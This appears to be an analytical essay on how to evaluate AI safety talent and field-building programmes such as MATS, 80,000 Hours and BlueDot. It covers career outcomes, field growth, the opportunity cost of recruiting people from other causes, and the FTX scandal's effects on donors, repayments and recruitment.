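Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put Nanda in touch with safety researchers, including some at AI companies. Nanda then did internships, including one at DeepMind, and later took a job at Anthropic. Wu ran Harvard's AI safety group and applied to several AI companies before several people convinced him to join OpenAI. In both cases the community made a job at an AI company easier to imagine and get. Whether that was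 good depends on what Nanda and Wu achieved there compared with what they would have achieved elsewhere, which evaluators can't determine from job titles.

Company researchers who mentor fellows add to the prestige of AI companies. They give fellows good training and references, but also show them that successful safety researchers work at these companies. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. Outside funders do not pay for that programme, but they may pay for the bootcamps and student groups whose best members apply to it.

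An evaluator who gave no credit for jobs at frontier labs would count at most 20 of the 106 alumni in MATS's breakdown as successes. That seems much too strict, since some of the best-equipped safety research happens at these companies. But a funder who counts all 106 should explain why the 86 at companies are doing good. Publishing results separately for safety teams, capabilities teams and independent organisations would let readers decide how much credit to give each group.

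Bergal thinks the latest hires at some employers, including Anthropic's safety teams, could often do more good in field-building than in those jobs. One commenter went further, saying it would be a plus if recruitment efforts now produced few new employees for AI companies.

### Habryka's test

Habryka would judge a programme by whether its alumni end up with incentives to build more powerful AI and gain power, or with incentives to help others understand what is happening. Habryka offers this as a short, incomplete guide and expects some organisations to be exceptions, but is confident enough to make predictions about whole classes of programmes.

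Funders can apply the test before anyone has built or published anything. They can ask who will pay the alumni, whether they will own shares in an AI company, and whether they will be free to criticise their employer. OpenAI, for example, used to make departing staff sign agreements not to disparage it, which discouraged them from informing the public.

The test is hard to apply when someone's work and incentives conflict. A safety researcher at an AI company may publish discoveries that help everyone understand AI, while owning shares that gain value as the company builds more powerful systems. A government adviser gains personal power but may use it to pass a good law. The test also favours writing and discussion, the kind of work Habryka's own organisation does by running LessWrong. Habryka may still be right, but funders should check the prediction against what alumni do. They could classify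 programmes by Habryka's test now, and in a few years ask people who have not seen the classifications to judge the alumni's work.

### Money from AI company employees

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund did not object in principle to donations from employees of large AI companies, but had received little from them. In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected Anthropic's staff to give a lot more very soon. The commenter saw this as a reason to fund field-building immediately, because safety organisations would then be short of good people and projects rather than money, and training programmes take time to produce them.

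Donations from alumni who work at AI companies are an indirect benefit of sending safety-minded people there. If an alumnus makes a fortune at Anthropic and gives half of it to safety groups, an evaluator who counts only the alumnus's research will miss most of the good. People who invest in AI companies and donate to safety work make a similar argument, that they will have the most to give if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money.

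But the donors' wealth then depends on the success of companies that safety groups may need to criticise. A group that campaigns for a strict limit on training runs could be asking its donors to accept a large loss. The number of Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that many might accept it. Even so, a group may soften its criticism without being asked. Funders could require the groups they support to publish what share of their income comes from AI company employees. Researchers could then compare the positions of groups that depend heavily on this money with those of groups that don't.

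## What growth does to the community itself

Donations from AI company employees would pay for many more people to enter AI safety. Some newcomers start organisations, bring in friends or train the people who come after them. But newcomers also need jobs and mentors, and if too many arrive at once, the quality of research and debate may fall.

### Alumni who hire, recruit and teach

MATS gave Marius Hobbhahn time to develop a research plan, run experiments and find the first staff for Apollo Research, according to his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Apollo had about 19 staff in 2025, and Hobbhahn has since become a MATS mentor. If Apollo would not exist without MATS, as Hobbhahn believes, one fellowship led to about 19 jobs and supervision for later fellows.

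About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, according to MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 programme. MATS had trained 446 fellows by then, so this would be about 45 founders. But Kidd gives the same 10% for alumni who founded "orgs or teams", so some may have started a team inside an existing organisation. A handful of the 129 alumni of Pivotal, another research fellowship, have also founded organisations. One is Catalyze Impact, which helps other people start AI safety groups.

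Recruits also bring in people they know. Rachel Weinberg discovered effective altruism through friends in high school, started a university group and later founded The Curve, an AI conference. The Center for AI Safety's models leave out chains like this.

Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field needs many more founders, and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder. The number of researchers in the field grows by about 25% a year. At that rate it would grow sixfold in eight years, but Kidd would like it to grow 10- to 100-fold. MATS (2026) has since added a track for founders and field-builders, and now runs three cohorts a year instead of two.

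A critic who had helped select grants for the Long-Term Future Fund replied that the most obvious founders to come out of AI safety are those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mechanize. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the community that sold training environments to AI companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would follow. Counting organisations can't settle the dispute, because one very harmful company could outweigh dozens of small, useful ones.

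### More applicants than jobs

In 2023, critics said field-builders were producing more aspiring researchers than the field could employ. MATS replied that its alumni had already started three teams that were hiring, and that it expected more funders and organisations to appear. It also offered a four-month extension, because two months were sometimes too short to recognise a promising researcher. It still counted as successes alumni who returned to universities or industry, if they did more relevant work there or learned skills that would get them hired later.

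MATS was right about funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $350 million in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation expected to go from nothing to $250 million. The field has also grown, from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, counting only people at recognised AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of this growth to public interest in language models, but says the field probably would not have grown nearly as much without field-builders.

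Even so, competition has become much tougher. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Fellowship applications grow by 80% a year, so the number of applicants per working researcher doubles about every two years. Pivotal accepts around 3%. These acceptance rates exaggerate the shortage somewhat, because the same people apply to several programmes. Some also complete more than one. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote programme, and 9 who had gone between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

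Organisations founded by alumni have created too few jobs to ease the shortage much. Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex, three research groups with MATS founders, had about 29 staff in total in 2025, while a single MATS cohort has about 100 fellows. Most MATS alumni find safety work, so the shortage probably mainly affects people from less prestigious programmes and people who never get into a programme.

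More money doesn't solve this quickly, because newcomers need supervision. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who can already work alone. A recommendation from a trusted colleague counts for more than interviews or publications. Some large organisations had room for more juniors, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

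The field doesn't seem to lack people who want to mentor. Applications to mentor at MATS have been growing by 120% a year, faster than applications to be a fellow, and MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether MATS rejected the others because it thought they would be poor mentors or because it had no room for them.

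Mentoring takes time from good researchers, but the field usually gains more research than it loses. Suppose a fellow takes two hours a week for twelve weeks from a mentor who is ten times as productive as an ordinary researcher. The field loses the equivalent of 240 hours of an ordinary researcher's work, or six full-time weeks. A fellow who goes on to do useful work for a year easily makes up for that loss, but one who leaves the field does not.

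### Deference and easy projects

MATS also acknowledged in 2023 that fellows might adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. It therefore asked each fellow to write a research plan after a month, explaining which danger the project addressed and how the work would help. It also invited speakers who disagreed with one another and housed fellows from different research groups together. Several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'.

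The pressure to defer has probably grown since then. If a mentor's recommendation largely decides who gets hired, a fellow has a good reason not to argue with the mentor. MATS has repeatedly run workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but fellows showed little interest in them compared with its seminars. Kidd says fellows now spend much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they did three years ago, and thinks this is good.

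Short programmes also favour research that is easy to supervise and finish. One mentor who walked around a recent MATS poster session thought most of the projects were shallow. A finished project helps fellows' careers more than time spent thinking, even when their mentors want them to think. This mentor has begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking without producing anything.

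Employers reinforce the preference for quick results. Teichman found that they mostly want researchers who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. But most of the technical organisations expect people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. A funder who judges programmes by how quickly alumni get jobs may therefore be paying for skills that will soon matter less.

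Growth could also improve debate by bringing in outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about AI may have lost some of academia's strengths when they built a separate intellectual world. Experienced academics could bring some of those strengths back, but undergraduates recruited through a course probably won't.

### When another entrant adds nothing

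Kidd expects a larger field to achieve more in total even if its average researcher is worse. A made-up example shows when this stops being true. Suppose that in a field of N people, the average person's work is worth 1 − N/10,000 a year. The total is N(1 − N/10,000), and one more person adds about

1 − 2N/10,000,

which is zero when N is 5,000. Suppose also that each entrant brings in r others over the next five years, and that r is 2.

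| People in the field | Average value per person | Total value | Added by one entrant | Added by the entrant and two recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.75 | 1,875 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.4 | 2,400 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Recruiting others multiplies an entrant's effect by 1 + r, whether that effect is good or bad. A field of 2,500 people that grows by 25% a year would reach the formula's turning point of 5,000 in about three years. But the 10,000 in the formula is invented, so the real turning point could be much further away or might not exist.

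Whether growth can reduce the field's total output depends on why the average falls. If newcomers are only less able than the people already in the field, they lower the average but still add to the total. The total can fall only if they make other people's work worse, for example by taking up mentors' time or filling forums with bad arguments. Suppose a newcomer does half as much as an average researcher, or 1,000 hours' worth of work a year. In a field of 2,500 people, the newcomer adds nothing overall if everyone else loses 24 minutes a year, roughly the time it takes to read two bad forum posts. Most people in the field will never come across most newcomers, so the average loss is probably smaller, but grantmakers and people who review applications could lose far more.

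Kidd thinks the field can limit these harms. Advanced programmes and funders can set high standards, forums can make weak posts less visible, and funders can slow growth if these measures fail. Kidd's critic objected that some of the people excluded by these filters will feel that the field owes them a place, learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and press for lower standards, as the critic believes has happened at elite universities. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards with every programme and felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them.

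The critic thought the typical MATS fellow had obviously become worse, and claimed that half of the fellows could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected this and pointed to rising mentor ratings and coding-test scores. MATS's analysis of its selection data (2026) supports neither view. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and scores on the coding test did not predict those ratings.

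Stable ratings don't rule out a decline in what fellows understand about AI risk, since Kidd agrees that more and more mentors care mainly about technical skill. The falling acceptance rate doesn't rule it out either, because an increase in weak or insincere applications would also lower it. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly, and found that most fellows in the eighth were very concerned about the danger but some seemed never to have thought about it. MATS could test the critic's claim by asking outsiders to grade old and new research plans without knowing which cohort they came from.

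### Newcomers and better AI

Some newcomers may also arrive too late to do useful research. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed in 2026 that about half of the people who took up AI safety in the next year would always be worse at research than AI systems. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, and would already give introductory programmes lower priority.

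Teichman's interviews partly support this. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers also got more out of AI tools, because they noticed when the AI had designed a program badly, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite.

If the commenter is right, training newcomers is less valuable but may still be worthwhile. Suppose a newcomer trains for one year, does useful research for two, and then permanently falls behind AI. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20%, those two years are worth 1.44 years of work today, compared with 4 for a long career that starts at the same time. If this happens to half of newcomers, the average value of a newcomer's work falls by about a third.

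Others replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. On this view, they do more by helping the public and politicians understand the situation, or by building tools that help countries and companies cooperate. Managers and organisers matter too. The original commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but pointed out that people who can't contribute to research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators.

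If this reply is right, field-builders are training too many researchers. In 2025, the field had more than 20 full-time fellowships, and perhaps only three were for people who did not want to do research. Yet some of the hardest jobs to fill are in operations, management and grantmaking. One experienced hiring manager defended the emphasis on research by arguing that a technical person can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical training can't easily learn to set research priorities. This is a good reason to give research managers technical training, but a weaker reason to give it to people who run events or talk to journalists.

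### The people programmes turn away

Most people who try to enter the field through a fellowship experience it mainly through application forms. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on MATS without getting a place, including 4 on the general application and 13 on applications to particular mentors. If all 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had spent 4 hours, and the 600 who reached the last stage another 13, the total would be about eight years of full-time work. The 120 fellows would spend about 29 years in the programme. Some of the applicants' time isn't wasted, since they can reuse their answers elsewhere.

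Rejected applicants may also give up. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all of them recommended applying again, while nearly half suggested BlueDot, which many of the recipients had presumably already tried. ML4Good does better, with seven versions of its letter, and it encourages overqualified applicants to apply as teachers.

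Nobody knows how many of these people leave the field, because the main programmes don't publish what happens to them. MATS's analysis recommends recording how returning applicants did last time, but this would miss everyone who never came back. Programmes do publish job placements and organisations founded. Pivotal also reports that fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game. None of these figures would reveal a decline in the quality of debate. A funder could look for one by paying experienced researchers to grade a random sample of forum posts and papers from each year since 2022, with names and dates removed.

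## People drawn away from other causes and from academia

The opportunity cost of talent is the value, by the evaluator's own standards, of the work that people who join AI safety would otherwise have continued or started. If nobody as good replaces the fellow who used to run vaccination campaigns, fewer children get vaccinated, and a funder who cares about those children should subtract that loss from the value of the fellow's research. A funder who thinks safety research is ten times as valuable as vaccination campaigns should still subtract a tenth of the research's value.

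The size of the loss depends on who fills the gap. Let v be the value of a year's work in the new job and u the value of a year's work in the old one. Let r be the share of the new work that somebody else would have done if the recruit had stayed away, and s the share of the old work that a successor takes over. Each year, the move gains the world

(1 − r)v − (1 − s)u.

If r and s are equal, the move does good whenever v is greater than u, but r and s may differ widely. Suppose so many good people apply for a junior safety job that r is 0.8, while a small charity struggles to replace its only data analyst, so that s is 0.3. The move then does harm if the old work was worth more than about 29% as much as the new work.

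A programme takes work away from other fields only if it changes what people would otherwise have done. If the vaccination organiser was about to leave for a software company anyway, the campaigns lost nothing because of the fellowship. If MATS only brought the organiser's move to AI safety forward by six months, the campaigns lost six months of work and AI safety gained about as much.

### How the cost drops out of estimates

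BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes. This figure doesn't account for the value of the work people left, so a doctor who closed a clinic would count the same as a graduate who gave up bar work.

The multiplier argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes the value of the work the recruiter gives up, but not that of the recruit's old work. To include the recruit's loss, an evaluator can replace q, the relative value of the recruit's new work, with q minus the value of the old work. If the old work was worth half as much as the new, a recruiter with forty years left who spends one of them recruiting an equally able person needs a 1 in 20 chance of success to break even, instead of 1 in 40.

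The Center for AI Safety's toy example values the ten undergraduates' alternative research at 0. If that research is worth half as much as their safety research, the programme's benefit falls from 11.6 to 5.8 QARYs, and its score from 58 to 29 QARYs per $1 million. The full models subtract only research that is relevant to AI safety, so they would subtract nothing for someone who would otherwise have worked on a malaria drug. The conversion of Arb Research's results for AI Safety Camp into about 75 QARYs per $1 million also subtracts nothing for the work people left. Halving the value of each career change would lower that figure to about 38.

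Leaving the cost out does little harm if recruits give up little of value, and for some programmes that may be true.

### What MATS fellows would otherwise have done

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports what that summer's 60 fellows might have done without the programme. Half might have done research independently, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Fellows could choose more than one answer. None of the individual plans it quotes involves another charitable cause. One fellow would have been writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics. Another would have been supporting capabilities research, which most safety funders consider harmful, so the opportunity cost in that case was probably negative.

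Seventeen fellows also compared MATS with what they would otherwise have done that summer. Nine thought the alternative would have been somewhat less useful, and eight thought it would have been much less useful. This is weak evidence, because the question was optional and the fellows were judging a programme they had chosen themselves.

The mathematician may also have left the thesis only for the summer, and the loss to mathematics is much larger if they never went back. Among fellows who stayed on for an extension of a later programme, MATS found that 33% were doing independent research by December 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. Anyone in that last group who had left useful work was, for the time being, a loss to both fields.

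The careers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* are similar. Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD, and Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, took a semester off college. Ryan Kidd comes closest to having changed causes, moving from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk. On this evidence, MATS probably takes few people from other charitable work. The work people leave behind could be much more valuable when programmes recruit them mid-career.

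### Recruiting people who already do good

A commenter on the same essay asked whether field-builders count the opportunity cost at all. The commenter did not see why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should work on AI safety. The commenter had met dozens of such people who seemed to be under pressure to switch, whatever their skills or interests.

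Someone replied that AI safety also needs policy researchers, managers, recruiters and communications staff, so recruits can still use their earlier experience. They knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. They agreed that not everyone should switch, but thought a lot of people should, because they saw the situation as an emergency. They also worried that some talented people stay away because they underrate themselves. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work consider that work, without discouraging the rest.

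The two doctors' cases show that a switch can produce good work, but not that it was worthwhile on balance. An evaluator would also need to know what happened to their old jobs. The loss was small if a hospital replaced one of them within a month with somebody just as good, but it could be large if a health ministry lost the only person who understood its tuberculosis programme. Former employers could answer this in a short phone call.

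*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests that the field look for people who are already successful elsewhere. Its model is Praxis, a two-day event whose organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. The organisers now help interested participants apply for jobs and programmes. The paper raises the question of whether the same approach could work for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals, with grants to pay for their transition.

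The proposal gives serious attention to the secure, well-paid careers that recruits would give up, but it does not estimate what everyone else would lose. That loss may be very small if the recruit is a champion debater who advises companies on mergers, but large if the recruit is a physicist working on better batteries. Choosing people by their track record makes it more likely that they will be hard to replace. One commenter was more excited about spreading ideas through participants' professional circles than about recruiting a few participants. This would also take less away from other fields, because a physicist who explains AI risk to colleagues can keep working on batteries.

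### Movement between causes

Surveys of effective altruists show how their priorities change, but not how many of them change jobs. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined the movement. Of the 784 who described their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. Just over half of those who had switched chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause, but that category includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI risk.

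Respondents coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, after Rethink Charity controlled for other differences between respondents. The coaching may have changed their minds, but people who already cared about the long-term future may also have been more likely to ask for it.

By 2024, concern about AI had risen further. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found AI risks level with global health and poverty at the top of the ratings. Animal welfare had also risen, while biosecurity had fallen since the previous survey. On average, respondents wanted about 35% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes, slightly more than that to people alive today, and about 24% to animals. The most engaged respondents would give long-term causes 39%, compared with 30% among the less engaged. If the most engaged are also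 the most likely to change careers for a cause, people could move into AI work faster than these averages suggest.

Some people in the movement think this has already happened. *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* (2026) predicts that new money and talent will not reach animal causes. Frontier Animals, in an appeal for donations to projects on AI and animals, complains that the animal welfare movement has almost no money or technical talent, while billions of dollars have gone into AI safety. The shortage may well be real, but AI safety didn't necessarily cause it, since few machine learning engineers worked on animal welfare to begin with. A shortage does make each departure more harmful, because s is low.

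The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, proposes a compromise in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). The movement would work on how AI will change society as a whole, including the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, instead of focusing on traditional AI safety or returning to its older causes. This would give people a wider choice of problems, but it could draw even more of them away from global health.

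### 80,000 Hours turns towards AI

80,000 Hours used to advise people on careers in many causes, although it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says the organisation will do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and that those areas will be more neglected as a result. 80,000 Hours still doesn't think everyone should work on AI, and it kept its older advice online. Its job board lists other roles, but sets a higher bar for including them.

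In the announcement, 80,000 Hours originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. It kept that date through January 2026 and then changed it to "within the next decade". It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Later dates weaken the case for leaving a useful job immediately, since somebody could finish a vaccination project first and still have years to work on AI.

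When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on a forum for effective altruists, a University of Chicago student group organiser expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. A critic argued that if AI is about to transform the world, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts. 80,000 Hours staff agreed that this work was important and planned to keep covering it where it affects how AI turns out.

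A cause can lose people when the podcast covers it less, even if nobody changes jobs. About 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and staff expected the share to rise to around 80% over the next two years. One listener thought that people inspired by episodes on other subjects would mostly not have worked on AI safety instead. If so, when the podcast replaces an episode on insect welfare with one on AI, insect welfare loses recruits who mostly won't go into AI safety. AI safety gains only if the new episode attracts other people. Staff acknowledged that the change had major downsides, including less help for other pressing problems, but thought the benefits were greater.

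A narrower focus could even lose AI safety some recruits. The person who managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide found the organisation while looking for ways to do good, and would probably have skipped a website about AI. They later gave more to AI than to any other cause. Other commenters were less worried. One pointed out that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers also give career advice, and that the arguments for the change do not imply that people already doing well in another cause should leave it. This is reasonable as long as donors pay for the alternatives to grow.

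### What universities lose

If a promising academic leaves to join a safety nonprofit, a university loses a teacher, a supervisor and perhaps someone who speaks publicly about AI. It can probably replace the teacher, because many people want academic jobs. But the successor may not supervise students on AI safety or persuade sceptical colleagues that the subject is serious. An academic who would have trained three safety researchers over a career may do less for the field by leaving to do research alone than by staying.

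The Center for AI Safety's weights give a rough idea of how large this loss could be. The Center counts a professor as ten research scientists, so a student with a 10% chance of becoming a professor of AI safety would be worth as much, in expectation, as somebody certain to become a research scientist. But professorships take years to reach, and if this one came eight years from now, the student would need a chance of roughly 60% at the Center's 20% discount rate. Funders who expect powerful AI soon therefore have little reason, on AI safety grounds, to keep students in academia, while those who expect it later have much more.

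Many technical recruits might have left universities anyway. In the summer of 2023, 41% of MATS fellows named a technology company as a possible alternative. Only 10% were in a PhD programme, and another 13% already had a PhD. A cohort of 60 therefore included about six doctoral students, some of whom would have gone into industry without MATS. The loss to universities is probably small, at least in computer science, but it could be larger in fields where companies recruit less heavily. In early 2026, for example, a philosopher or pure mathematician who joined AI safety was probably more likely than a machine learning engineer to be giving up an academic career.

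### Disagreements about values and about facts

People who disagree about whether a doctor should switch to AI safety may disagree about values, facts, or both. The table gives the net value of one year after a switch, where 1 is the value of a year of the recruit's safety work. It assumes nobody else would have done that work.

| Value of the old work | No one takes it over | A successor does half of it | A successor does 90% of it |
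|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −9 | −4 | 0 |

Asking former employers about successors would show which column applies, but not which row, because the row depends partly on how much people, animals and future generations matter. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' announcement, one critic argued that putting AI risk above global health requires longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. Another commenter disagreed, guessing that a few billion dollars of campaigning could delay dangerous AI by a year. If that AI were otherwise certain to kill all eight billion people alive, each extra year of life would cost about a dollar or less. This estimate does not require special concern for future generations, but it relies on very optimistic assumptions about what campaigning can achieve.

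Another critic feared that if people keep control of very powerful AI, they may use it to farm animals on a far larger scale. For somebody who believes this, some successful safety work does more harm than good, and a recruit's move into it would not be worthwhile however well a replacement did the recruit's old job. A funder who gives little weight to animals would reach the opposite conclusion about the same recruit, even if the two agreed on every fact about the recruit's career.

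## How scandals spread to other funded projects

A project can also lose money, recruits and influence because of something people elsewhere did. Creditors may demand back money the project has already spent. Its other donors may leave, good applicants may stay away, and politicians or journalists may stop listening to anyone in the field.

The best-documented case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years in prison for fraud, according to Fortune (2024). He had been a leading donor to effective altruism and, through a foundation called the Future Fund, to AI safety.

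### What the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund launched in February 2022, and by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for work on AI, worth about $20 million, and another 61 were for effective altruism, worth $34 million. Some of the effective altruism money probably also helped to recruit people for AI safety.

Most of the AI grants came from "regrantors", more than 100 people who each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give to projects they knew about. The fund's staff checked each proposal, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. These checks covered the recipients but not the donor, the source of the danger.

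The Future Fund's grants probably did some good before the money ran out. In the 2023 survey that Bergal uses in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 7 of 329 respondents named the Future Fund among the four main influences on their careers, while 6 named MATS.

### Money demanded back

After a bankruptcy, the estate (the people managing the company's remaining assets) can sue to recover gifts, even from charities that spent them honestly. The largest repayment in this community came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It paid the estate $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The payment came entirely from FTX's own money and from donors who had agreed to this use, so Effective Ventures could promise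 new donors that their gifts would not fund the settlement. BERI, a charity that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX funds.

Repayment was harder for Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven. It had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) reports that the organisation returned about half of the money (about $2 million) and spent another 15% (about $600,000) on legal fees. The case also took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

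Jaan Tallinn and a partner organisation provided $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement. In return, Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million. Because of this arrangement, when Lightcone appealed for donations in December 2025, three years after the collapse, the fund added 12.5 cents to each dollar instead of the 25 cents Lightcone had applied for.

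Small projects were probably safer from lawsuits. A commenter on the forum thread *Habryka's quick takes* cites court papers in which the estate called it uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures. Another commenter said the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour. At that rate, $50,000 would pay for 25 hours of work, and 119 of the Future Fund's 262 grants were for less than $50,000.

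An evaluator should not count all the repaid money as a loss to the world, because it went to people whom FTX owed, but legal fees and lost time are real losses. Still, a charity that considers only its own budget has little reason to check its donors. Suppose it thinks there is a one in three chance that a donor is a fraud, and that it would then lose 65% of the gift, as Lightcone did. It still expects to keep about 78 cents of every dollar, while the donor's victims bear most of the harm. Effective Ventures has since tightened its checks on donors.

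Effective Ventures' projects shared two legal entities, so a lawsuit over one project's money could threaten all of them. After the settlement, Effective Ventures announced that it would turn the projects into independent organisations over one or two years. This limits how far a scandal can spread, but each project then has to pay for its own board, accountants and legal advice.

Lightcone lets several small projects use its charitable status, mostly for free. These projects received about $1 million in donations in 2025, and Habryka estimates that the arrangement saved them $40,000 to $120,000 in fees. If a lawsuit against Lightcone would cost them a year's donations, the savings are worth the risk only if the chance of such a lawsuit is below about 4% a year on the low estimate, or 12% on the high one.

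### Donors and recruits who stayed away

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) used public data to show a broad decline in effective altruism activity after the collapse. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity, fell by about 70%. Donations to EA Funds in the first eight months of 2023 were 35% lower than in the same period of 2022.

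The 35% drop is weaker evidence than it looks. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* reports that these donations were also 66% lower than in 2021, so they must have fallen by about 48% between 2021 and 2022, before FTX collapsed. Cryptocurrency prices had also been falling since late 2021, which had presumably made some donors poorer.

Giving in December, when many people make their yearly donations, is better evidence. In December 2022, EA Funds received 2.6 times its average for the previous three months, compared with 5.2 times in 2021 and 4.3 times in 2020. Giving in the month after the collapse was therefore 40% to 50% lower than the pattern of those two years would predict. The timing suggests that FTX was a major cause, though one bad December doesn't show how long the effect lasted. At 80,000 Hours, newsletter sign-ups and applications for careers advice dipped in early 2023 and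 recovered by the third quarter. The organization's low marketing spending in late 2022 probably explains part of the dip.

Donors seem to have distinguished between the effective altruism movement and its causes. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) includes reports from fundraisers for projects linked to Effective Ventures. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about movement-building, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. Fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered. The Long-Term Future Fund received $875,000 in September 2023, compared with $1.3 million in the previous eight months combined.

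It is harder to tell how many people the scandal kept out of AI safety, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. The field kept growing quickly, though it might have grown faster without the scandal. LessWrong's traffic jumped in 2023, which Habryka attributes largely to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, and the spike was over by late 2024. Habryka suspected that FTX had reduced traffic somewhat. Even so, Lightcone Infrastructure reports that 2025 was the site's busiest year yet, with almost twice as many users as in previous years.

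A similar scandal today would probably put off fewer recruits. Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people now doing important AI safety work came to it through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. A scandal at MATS or BlueDot might do the field more harm than one at an effective altruist charity.

### What surveys found

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so they did not connect FTX with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) estimates that between 1% and 3% of adults had some idea of what effective altruism was, roughly the same as in polls from May 2022, before FTX collapsed. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), a survey of about 5,600 American adults for the research group Rethink Priorities, puts the figure at 1–2%, with no reliable change since the first wave in 2024.

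Among those who knew what effective altruism was, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. So at most about one in 180 American adults knew about the movement and disliked it. People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than those who had not (4.4 compared with 5.6), and most of those with negative views had heard of FTX. But Jamie E pointed out that some of the critics may have come across effective altruism only because of the scandal, so this doesn't show that hearing about FTX would turn a supporter against the movement. Awareness of FTX fell from 19% of adults in 2024 to 16% in 2025.

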